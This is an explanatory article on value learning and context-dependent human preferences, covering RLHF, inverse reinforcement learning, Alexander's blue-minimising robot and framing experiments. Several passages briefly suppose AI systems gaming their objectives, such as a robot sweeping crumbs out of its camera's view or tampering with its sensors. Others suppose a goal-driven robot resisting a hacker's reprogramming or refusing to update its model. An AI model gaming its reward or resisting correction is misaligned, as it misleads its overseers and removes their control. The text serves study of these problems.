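# Context-Dependent Human Preferences and the Blue-Minimising Robot in Value Learning

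## What value learning tries to infer, and what counts as context

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want from what they say and do, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and it takes much of its vocabulary from economics and decision theory. Like those fields, it faces the problem that people's choices shift with the wording of a question, the other options available and the time of asking, so it is unclear whether people have a stable set of wants for a machine to find. The writer Scott Alexander illustrates this doubt with a simple case, a thought experiment about a robot that seems to have a goal until its surroundings change.

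### Why infer wants instead of writing them down

For some tasks, programmers can simply write down the goal. A chess program needs little more than a definition of checkmate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose goals are much harder to specify. A programmer would have to define "the table is clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition will often reward behaviour that satisfies no one. For example, the robot might sweep the crumbs out of its camera's view. Human values as a whole look even harder to specify. The philosopher Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, judges them too complex to program explicitly and suggests that the best hope may be a system that learns them.

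One advantage of learning values from human judgments is that people can often recognise a good result that they could not have specified or produced. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the main reasons why human judgments make useful training data. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, adds that small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses. A commenter on Shah's essay objected that someone still has to specify how to interpret the data, including what to do when people contradict themselves, and can get that wrong too.

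AI companies describe some of their aims in prose, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's models should behave. A training algorithm can't maximise prose, so the developer still has to turn it into examples or scores, and Lambert expects some difference between what goes into training and what comes out.

### A narrow task or everything a person values

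*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a spectrum of ways to learn what someone wants. At the narrow end, an assistant learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. At the ambitious end, the system learns the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the user's death.

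Shah defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. It aims to go beyond imitation, because a system that copies people can at best match them, whereas one that has learned what they care about could find better ways of getting it. That requires judging situations no human has met. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* describes narrow value learning as aiming only for the behaviour people want within some limited domain, with no guarantee about novel circumstances.

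Inconsistent answers matter less for narrow value learning. Christiano is content with a narrow system that does at least as well as a human and makes only the improvements people would reliably recognise as improvements. Ambitious value learning requires settling questions that people often answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases.

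### Utility, reward and what "fixed" means

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Because the outcome of an act is rarely certain, decision theorists calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

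The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker ends up dry and encumbered either way. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Utilities of 8, 4 and 2 would keep the outcomes in the same order but make leaving the umbrella the better choice, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on the scale's zero point or unit.

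Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high score. Its counterpart to the utility function is the reward function, which scores states or actions step by step. The utility of a whole course of events is the sum of these scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier, so a step-by-step score can reward promise-keeping only if the description of the present state already records the promise. Shah treats utility and reward functions as interchangeable, provided both are allowed to depend on history.

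Evidence about these functions comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer when asked, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. Neither is quite the preference itself. In an essay on revealed preference, the economists Rubinstein and Salant distinguish choices from mental preferences, which can exist even where there is nothing to choose. For example, someone can prefer spring to autumn without ever being able to choose between them.

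Here, a utility function is fixed if it ranks outcomes the same way no matter how or when the person is asked. A person with fixed preferences can still make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a label, but these mistakes scatter around one answer and tend to average out with enough data. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove an effect of context, because the person tends to give the same shifted answer each time.

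Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning an AI with a person's reward function assumes that the person's preferences are static, cover every pair of outcomes, and are unaffected by context or other people. They favour the view that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values rather than looking them up in a ready-made ranking.

Shah defends a less demanding notion of a true utility function. Given a ranking of every possible sequence of actions, some utility function makes the best sequence optimal, so a utility function worth having exists as long as the ranking does. Another commenter replied that much of the ranking would consist of difficult judgment calls, and that no one could properly describe a standard for getting them right. Even if Shah is right that such a function exists, that doesn't determine which answer a learner should accept when the same person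 gives two conflicting ones.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy, the full rule that says what an agent does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way and estimates the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its first formal statement, for behaviour that they assumed to be optimal. With a human driver as the subject, the method goes roughly like this:

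1. Record what the driver does: speeds, following distances, lane changes.
2. Assume a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act.
3. Search for the reward function under which that model best accounts for the record. In practice this can mean finding how much weight the driver gives to each feature of the drive, such as speed or distance from other cars.
4. Give the reward function to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which works out how to drive.

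The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, explains why one would infer the driver's reward function rather than copy the driver directly. It quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Much depends on the second step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, while a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The most common noisy model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. How much a crude model matters depends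 on the purpose. The inferred reward has to match the driver's real aims if the goal is to learn those aims, but Skalse and Abate observe that it need not match them if the goal is only to clone the driver.

### Inferring rewards from judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgments of what a system does, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues scaled this approach up to modern neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and the contractors said which clip was better, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

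For language models, Lambert describes three steps. The developer first trains a model that can follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer by giving each a single score. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this step usually includes a penalty for making the model too different from the one it started as.

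RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. A newer part rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Preference data still matters where no such check exists, as in Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Which poem is better depends only on what readers prefer.

Fitting a reward model requires a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which r stands for the score:

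P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. If people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The gaps also add up. If people also prefer B to a third answer C 75 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.2 and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 90 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

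With only two options and β set to 1, Boltzmann rationality gives this formula. Both methods therefore assume that a reward or utility function lies behind the data. In a language model's reward model, the score depends on the user's prompt and the answer, but not on which other answer the rater saw, how the screen presented the two, or how many comparisons the rater had already made that day. Real judgments can depend on these factors, and Lambert mentions preferences that shift over a long labelling session as one influence the set-up leaves out.

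### Five kinds of context

Context means anything that can change a choice without changing the outcomes on offer or how likely they are. Economists have formalised much of this idea. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of available options and f is a "frame": observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and an online shop's default option. Dalton and Ghosal discuss this definition alongside the very similar "ancillary condition" from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* (2009).

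For value learning it helps to separate five kinds, each with an invented but ordinary example.

- Description: a shopper buys mince labelled "90% lean" and passes over the same mince labelled "10% fat". A change like this, due to wording alone, is a framing effect.
- Choice set: a café customer orders a small coffee when the sizes are small and medium, but a medium once the board also lists a large. The extra option has reversed the ranking of the other two. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding or removing a third option should leave that ranking alone.
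- Method of asking: someone choosing between two holidays picks the quiet one, yet names a higher price for the lively one when a friend asks what each would be worth.
- Reference point: an employee keeps whichever of two pension plans the employer has ticked in advance. Salant and Rubinstein model such a person as adding a bonus to the value of the default, so that a rival plan has to be better by more than the bonus. Valuing outcomes by their distance from a starting point, and not by their absolute level, is reference dependence.
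- The person's state at the time: a hungry shopper fills the trolley with snacks for the following week, and after lunch would have bought half as many.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to see how much of a ranking remains when choices depend on context. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Someone who always follows a fixed ranking without ties unambiguously chooses one option over the other in every pair. The café customer doesn't do this with small and medium coffees, but may still unambiguously choose coffee over dishwater.

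### Wanting an umbrella only when it rains

A fixed utility function can account for many changes in behaviour. If the chance of rain falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the walker from the earlier example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, has an expected utility of 8 for leaving the umbrella at home and 5 for taking it. The walker's choice reverses when the chance of rain drops below 50 per cent, but the utility function stays the same. The walker would seem fickle to a learner that had a record of umbrella use but not of the forecasts, and adding the forecasts would explain the change.

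Salant and Rubinstein give a warning of this kind about their own framework. A matchmaker may pick one man for her first client and a different man for her second. The client is a relevant fact in this choice, not a frame, because pairing the same man with two different women produces two different outcomes, and a rational matchmaker should care about the difference.

Everyday examples can be hard to classify. Hunger makes a sandwich more enjoyable now, which is a fact about the outcome, but it doesn't change how much someone will enjoy a snack next Thursday. The café customer is a harder case. If the customer infers from the large coffee on the menu that this café's "small" is tiny, switching to a medium is a sensible response to new information about the drinks. If the customer already knew the sizes and just likes the middle option on any list, the switch is an effect of context. Someone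 who sees only the orders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

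## The blue-minimising robot and what it says about goals

Anyone watching the café customer has to guess the customer's reasons. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a simpler case. The reader knows the robot's whole program from the start, and the question is whether that program contains a goal at all. Alexander published the post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, as the first of sixteen listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*. The later posts turn from the robot to people, and much of the argument about both took place in the comments.

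### The program and the obvious guess

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It repeats one short routine:

1. Move forward a set distance.
2. Sweep the camera across the scene and measure the colour of the image as amounts of red, green and blue.
3. If the blue value passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the scene where the blue is.
4. Continue on its way.

An onlooker would soon conclude that the robot exists to destroy blue things, and could easily imagine a reason for building it. Alexander suggests it might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security made to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. As long as the robot meets only ordinary blue objects, the onlooker will predict its behaviour correctly.

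Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read or influence the program, so it learns about the robot only by watching what the robot does. It comes to the same conclusion as the onlookers, and believes that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. It is in much the same position as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which also has a record of behaviour but can't see the process that produced it.

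### The hologram and the lens

The guess fails in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres away. When the camera passes over the projector, the blue value stays below the threshold, so the robot doesn't fire. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires, and the beam passes through without effect. This happens every time the robot enters the room. Teaching the module exactly how projectors work makes no difference, because the routine never uses the module.

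Next, someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot now shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. Stuart Armstrong later described a version of the robot that corrects itself after changes of this kind, but Alexander's original has no instructions for doing so. The module understands that the robot is shooting the wrong objects, and it is ashamed that it can't find the will to shoot the right ones.

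The table compares the robot with a real minimiser of blue, a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that should leave the least blue in the world. A commenter added the mirror, and Alexander added the hacker in a reply in the comments.

| Setting | What the robot does | What a real minimiser of blue would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blue objects in view | Fires at them | Destroys them, with the laser or by any better means |
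| Grey projector casting a blue hologram | Fires at the hologram on every visit and leaves the projector alone | Disables the projector |
| The same room, after the module learns how projectors work | Fires at the hologram again | Uses the new knowledge to disable the projector |
| Someone arrives to fit the inverting lens | Carries on, unless the visitor is wearing blue | Tries to stop the visitor |
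| Inverting lens in place | Fires at yellow objects | Removes the lens, or fires at whatever registers as yellow |
| Blue-tinted mirror ahead | Fires at its own reflection and damages itself | Protects itself while there is blue left to destroy |
| A hacker starts to rewrite the program | Carries on | Tries to stop the hacker |

The walker with the umbrella also behaves differently in different conditions, but carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home serve the same goals. No such goal explains the robot's behaviour across these rows.

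One suggestion was that the robot only wants to minimise the blue it sees. Alexander replied that such a robot would fire its laser once, at its own camera, and then stay still until someone turned it off. Other commenters proposed that the robot prefers "seeing blue and shooting" to "seeing blue and not shooting". They had to change "shooting" to "trying to shoot" after someone pointed out that the robot would fire at a mirror even if the shot would destroy its own gun. After one more amendment, a commenter who had been defending the idea gave up describing the robot by its goals.

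### Behaviour-executors

In the story, the confused robot seeks advice, and Alexander uses the replies to poke fun at common explanations of why people fail to do what they say they want. One adviser tells the robot that it only pretends to care about blue to impress potential allies. Another says that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, which could agree to take turns. A third recommends techniques for staying focused on its goal. Alexander thinks each adviser is partly right, but that the basic mistake was to call the machine a blue-minimising robot. In the post's best-known line, he calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A behaviour-executor carries out rules without representing or pursuing an outcome.

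Someone could defend the claim that the robot has a goal by adding exceptions, saying that it minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting, the statistical term for fitting a curve so closely to existing data that it predicts new data badly. An observer who adds the hologram exception after visiting the projector room will still be wrong about the lens, and one who then adds an exception for lenses will be wrong about the mirror. With enough exceptions, the "goal" becomes a restatement of the program. An observer can always construct a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the program does next, but must know the program to do so.

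If the Department of Homeland Security built the robot, the department did have a goal. Its programmers wrote a routine that would serve this goal against enemies who wore blue and had no projectors or lenses. Alexander argues that attributing the goal to the robot confuses two levels, because the goal belonged to the department and was lost when the programmers turned it into code. A commenter similarly argued that the designer and the robot may both work towards the same end, but only the designer intends it.

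An observer who infers "destroy blue things" from the robot's ordinary behaviour may therefore have learned something true about the people who built it. Even this isn't certain, since, as another commenter remarked, blue aliens who thrived on laser energy would think the robot was an automatic baby feeder.

### Thermostats

A commenter named Richard thought Alexander had explained the robot's goal and then wrongly declared it unreal. Richard argued that saying the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like saying it has none because it consists of atoms. Explaining rainbows didn't show that they don't exist, and he thought the same was true of goals, which he took to be the quantities that control systems keep near a set value.

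A room thermostat is a familiar example of a control system. On a workbench, it looks like a device that opens or closes a switch in response to temperature. In a room, it keeps the temperature at its sensor steady, even if a candle beside the sensor causes the rest of the room to go cold. A strong enough source of heat or cold would overwhelm the thermostat, but Richard pointed out that this would reveal little about how it normally works. On his account, the robot controls the number of blue objects, with a set value of zero, and uses its laser to bring the number down. A blue object that the laser can't harm is likewise a disturbance too strong for the system.

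Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects, and compared the robot with one that really does aim to kill terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram that second robot to make cars, it would do anything it could to stop the hacker, because otherwise more terrorists would survive, whereas the blue-minimising robot would do nothing. Alexander conceded that the blue-minimising robot has goals on Richard's definition, though they are not "context-independent and reflective".

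The two of them therefore disagree mainly about the word "goal". Richard accepts that the robot doesn't look for other ways of achieving its goal when the laser fails, and this matters more to a value learner than whether the robot's aim counts as a goal. An ambitious value learner could extrapolate to new situations from an agent that does look for other ways. If it extrapolated from the blue-minimising robot, it would conclude that the robot wants to smash projectors, but nothing in the program corresponds to that desire.

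### Urges and goals: the cookie and the astronaut

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had commented under the post that the robot doesn't seem to steer the universe in any particular direction "across changes of context". He explained that it can't, because it has no model of the world to predict the results of its choices. Eleven days after the first post, in the tenth of the series, Alexander turned this remark into a test for human wants. The test asks whether a person who seems to want something would still act to bring about the same outcome if the circumstances changed.

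Suppose that someone on a diet has a cookie in front of them and feels tempted. An onlooker might say that part of this person wants cookies eaten. Alexander changes the circumstances in three ways:

- A red button would teleport a cookie from the shop straight into the dieter's stomach. The dieter feels no urge to press it.
- A green button would remove the urge to eat cookies. The dieter presses it without hesitation, even though fewer cookies will then get eaten.
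- Someone takes the cookie away and distracts the dieter until the dieter forgets it. On remembering later, the dieter isn't upset about having eaten one cookie fewer.

Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, reacts differently in each case. He would press a button that made him an astronaut. He would avoid one that removed the wish, because then he wouldn't become an astronaut. He would be angry if someone distracted him and he missed the applications to astronaut school. Alexander concludes that the dieter has an urge and Timmy has something closer to a genuine preference. Applying the same test, a commenter on the series argued that people who want peace on earth would refuse to press a button that ended their desire for it, whereas someone who "wants" heroin might press such a button and consider the problem solved.

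These reactions are imagined, and some readers will imagine others. A hungry dieter, for example, might well press the red button. Commenters also doubted parts of the test. One pointed out that an AI built only to make paperclips would have a very clear goal but wouldn't get angry when a supernova destroyed some of its factories, so anger is weak evidence of whether something has a goal. Another asked why addicts find it so hard to check themselves into rehab if their craving is only a response to a drug within reach. Someone answered that addicts expect rehab to be unpleasant immediately and to help only much later, which would explain their reluctance without a hidden goal of staying addicted.

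The same want can also pass the test on one day and fail it on another. Alexander separates urges from preferences roughly as psychologists separate ego-dystonic wishes, which feel alien to the person who has them, from ego-syntonic ones, which the person identifies with. A commenter described a desire to browse a favourite website that felt alien while preparing for a job interview and acceptable once the interview was over. A test meant to find preferences that hold across contexts may therefore give results that partly depend on context.

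Alexander also did not think that conscious goals easily qualify as a person's real goals. Many people sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing in life but give away much less than half their income.

### From the robot to people

Anyone with a camera, a laser and a few lines of code could build something like the blue-minimising robot, so behaviour that looks purposeful in one setting doesn't have to come from a goal. But we would need experiments to learn how much human behaviour works the same way. Alexander chose both the robot's program and the rooms, and Richard complained that the example was as close to pure stimulus and response as Alexander could make it.

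Alexander uses everyday examples to argue that people resemble the robot. Most people would run from a burning building, but few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that future medicine can revive it. Cryonics enthusiasts sometimes argue that anyone who would run from the fire must strongly dislike death, and therefore can't be sincere about accepting it in old age. Alexander observes that the argument works equally well in reverse, since someone who turns down cryonics evidently doesn't mind death much and so has little reason to run. Both versions assume that the mind holds a single value for death that governs every decision. Alexander thinks it more likely that fire triggers fleeing, that thoughts of old age don't trigger buying cryonics, and that people guess their opinion of death from their own behaviour.

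A commenter suggested another explanation, that people may have several preferences at once, such as wanting to live, to fit in and to put things off. In a fire, little competes with the wish to live, but the other preferences weigh against choosing cryonics. Someone with a single, fixed dislike of death could also sensibly run from a fire and decline cryonics, because running is free and usually works, while cryonics costs money and may never work. The example is compatible with Alexander's view but doesn't favour it over an ordinary utility function with several terms.

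A month after the robot first appeared, the writer Luke Muehlhauser asked what this meant for AI. On the traditional view, to want something is to want a certain state of affairs. To want tea, for instance, is to want a state of affairs in which one drinks tea. Muehlhauser noted that people's choices change with the framing of the options, and that some brain regions encode value relative to a reference point. He asked in what sense people want states of affairs and, if they don't, how anyone could tell an AI what kind of world to bring about. He thought we surely wouldn't want an AI to bring about one state of affairs over another just because of how someone had framed the options.

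Muehlhauser invited readers to compare people with the blue-minimising robot. The robot's program contains no representation of an outcome, but a person who chooses differently under two descriptions may well have an outcome in mind each time and value it inconsistently. A value learner can learn more from inconsistent wants than from none. A framing effect in one choice also doesn't mean that framing changes every choice, so an AI could still act on the café customer's preference for coffee over dishwater.

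### A robot with a real goal and a false picture of the world

Giving the robot a goal doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter on the original post observed that the robot isn't a consequentialist, since its decisions don't depend on their consequences. The programmer and writer Wei Dai agreed, but replied that people are at least partly consequentialists, and that this doesn't make the problem much easier.

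Wei Dai described a second robot, which behaves just like Alexander's but has a utility function. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. Its utility function gives negative value to blue cells. This robot does choose actions to bring about an outcome, but the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so Wei Dai asked what the robot "actually wants", given that nothing it cares about exists.

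Whether a blue vase looks blue depends on the light, the viewer's eyes and where the viewer stands. The utility function assigns values only to grids, so it doesn't determine whether the vase still counts as a blue cell when someone turns off the lamp.

One commenter thought the robot wants to take the action that minimises blue cells according to its current model, a rule that probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world, and added that the robot would never agree to replace its model with a better one. Another noticed that the robot could reduce the blue in its grid by tampering with its camera, and that this is as good a solution as using the laser unless the utility function requires the grid to match reality. A value learner could therefore recover this robot's utility function exactly and still not know what to do on its behalf.

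De Blanc (2011) had already described a more general form of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Decision-theoretic agents use a model, or ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of their actions. If an agent's goal refers to things in its ontology and the agent then upgrades to a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Ontological crisis* warns that people might not notice how an AI resolved the crisis until something goes wrong.

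Wei Dai later suggested that people have coped with changes of this kind by mostly keeping their everyday picture of the world and their everyday values, and using the formulas of physics only where they need them. They therefore never have to decide which patterns of particle movement count as pain, or as oneself. A commenter answered that learning that apples consist of atoms had never made it difficult to eat them. Apples are an easy case because a scientist and a greengrocer will nearly always agree about which things are apples, but they might disagree about whether an exact copy of a person is the same person. An AI that has to act on people's values in such a case can't avoid translating those values into physical terms, which people have so far managed to put off.

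### Asking the person

The commenter steven0461 thought Wei Dai's question was unimportant for the robot, which doesn't care what it "actually wants", but answerable for people, who do care and have extra mental structure that lets them think about the question and reply. If asked what they would want after some strange change in their understanding of the world, people might admit that they didn't know and ask to defer to a smarter version of themselves. On this view, working out someone's preferences means putting the question to whatever system that person would choose to answer it, rather than extrapolating from their habits. Steven0461 also denied that people are irrational when their stated preferences differ from their revealed ones, arguing that someone who seems from the outside to be pursuing a goal can still decide not to want it.

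This is a difference between people and the original program, but the ability to answer questions isn't enough. Another commenter imagined a robot that responds to the same question with a moving speech, asking to defer to a version of itself that is smarter, knows more and is nicer to strangers. Then it "goes right back to zapping blue". Alexander's side module is already close to this, since it can reflect and feel shame but has no effect on the laser.

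One commenter firmly believed that the module's wishes should count, rather than the program's. If the robot's program replaced the part of their brain that controls movement, they would conclude "I have lost control of my body" and not "I now care about blue". Alexander expected many people to react differently, and mentioned patients with brain damage who can't move an arm and explain that they just don't feel like it. Alexander argued in part that people infer their opinions from their behaviour. To the extent that they do, their answers to "what do you want?" partly describe their past behaviour, so asking them adds less to what we learn from observing them than steven0461 hoped. The patients with brain damage are unusual, however, and don't show how often healthy people explain themselves in this way.

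Asking people what they value has other limits. A commenter pointed out that people's philosophical intuitions differ much more than their basic desires do, so a method that relies on reflection could produce many different value systems. The answers also depend on the wording of the question.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Alexander argues that even if people are behaviour-executors, everyone finds it natural to describe them by their goals because doing so makes prediction possible. A player of the strategy game Civilization IV can't work through the code that runs the computer's side, but can assume that the computer is trying to win, and so expect it to attack an undefended city on the border or train pikemen against an army of horsemen. People predict one another in the same way, since nobody can calculate what a brain will do next from its neurons.

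As a commenter noted, this is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A second commenter was troubled by the similarity. If people don't really have goals, and it is just convenient to pretend they do, then their beliefs are equally in doubt, because the same strategy attributes both. The search for truth would be doubtful on both counts, since it involves beliefs and a goal concerning them. The commenter had been reading about the robot to find out the truth, and the argument seemed to imply that they had no such goal.

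This objection works against the claim that people have no goals at all, because anyone persuaded by the argument for that claim has formed a belief, probably in pursuit of an aim. It does not apply to what Alexander wrote about the robot, whose program contains neither beliefs nor aims, or to the more modest claim that people have fewer and less stable goals than they suppose. A related suggestion in the same discussion was that if humans fail some formal definition of having goals, such as the standard axioms of expected utility theory, it is easy enough to discard the definition.

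Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that having them involves nothing more. On this view, whether the blue robot has a goal depends on the range of situations in which someone has to predict its behaviour. Within the range its builders had in mind, "it wants to destroy blue things" predicts its behaviour very well.

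The range matters a great deal for AI alignment because people will want to rely on a system in situations where nobody has observed it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) discussed Dennett's idea on the AI Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah agreed with most of the essay but thought it understated how far the stance falls short of what alignment needs. An engineer who took the stance towards the blue-minimising robot would have predicted its behaviour correctly every time up to the day it first entered the projector room.

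## Experiments on people: the same options, different answers

Alexander invented the room in which the engineer's predictions about the robot failed. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have run comparable experiments on people. They keep the options the same, change one feature of the situation and count how many answers change. They have varied the wording, the method of asking, the other options on the list and the default, and they have tested whether people notice when they receive something they didn't choose. Some of the effects persisted when researchers tried hard to remove them, while others appear only under narrow conditions.

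### Saving 200 people or losing 400

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

- Programme A would save 200 people.
- Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

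Another 155 students read the same story, but with these programmes:

- Under programme C, 400 people would die.
- Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A, and only 22 per cent of the second group chose C. No student saw both versions, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the 50-percentage-point gap means that at least half the students would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

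Both programmes save 200 people on average, and someone can reasonably prefer either the certainty or the gamble. A utility function over the number of survivors could rank either one higher, but it couldn't rank the certainty higher when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble higher when they are described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they expect gains and accept it when they expect losses. "200 saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, and "400 die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

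Later researchers have usually found the effect too, but a smaller one. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reviews their results. In 2014, 36 teams repeated the experiment for the Many Labs project, and their combined estimate was between 53 and 67 per cent of the original effect, with 99 per cent confidence. Gaines also ran his own version in autumn 2020, asking 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of their state's COVID policy. The two wordings produced a gap of only about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. This gap was unusually small. Gaines compared it with 11 other estimates from the same year, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none was as large as the original.

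Gaines had thought that people would be harder to sway once a pandemic had made the question real to them, but the survey gave little support to this idea. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID and 6 points among those who didn't, although the group of 134 was too small to rule out chance. Gaines's wording may have mattered more. His version about survivors said that one option would "save 200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to notice the other 400.

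In the original problem, the description of programme A mentions only the people it saves, and the description of programme C only the people who die, whereas the descriptions of both gambles cover good and bad results. Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou attribute part of the framing effect to this mismatch in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses* (2024). Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, in one of 18 versions that differed in which results the descriptions mentioned (DeKay, 2024). The first two samples had 906 and 521 people. A third had 1,697, whom DeKay matched to US census data on age, income and other characteristics. DeKay reports in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026) that the earlier results held up in this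 larger sample, and that wording still affected people who read complete descriptions of both options.

The framing effect is therefore real, but its size depends on details that nobody would think to record as part of a person's preferences. To correct for it, a value learner would need data on more than whether the question mentioned gains or losses.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The students in the disease experiment each answered once. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, wanted to make the same person give conflicting answers. They had noticed that people who choose between bets attend mainly to the chances of winning, whereas people who put a price on a bet attend mainly to the amounts of money. So they built pairs in which one bet had better odds and the other a bigger prize. One pair looked like this:

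| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw several pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked a higher price for the long shot, although someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it.

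Random mistakes do not seem to explain these reversals, because they should produce reversals in both directions, and these went almost entirely one way. In 42.5 per cent of cases a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite happened in only 3.1 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, this preference governs both choices and prices, and students sometimes slip in either task. To fit the results of their three experiments, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 respectively, but it can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half.

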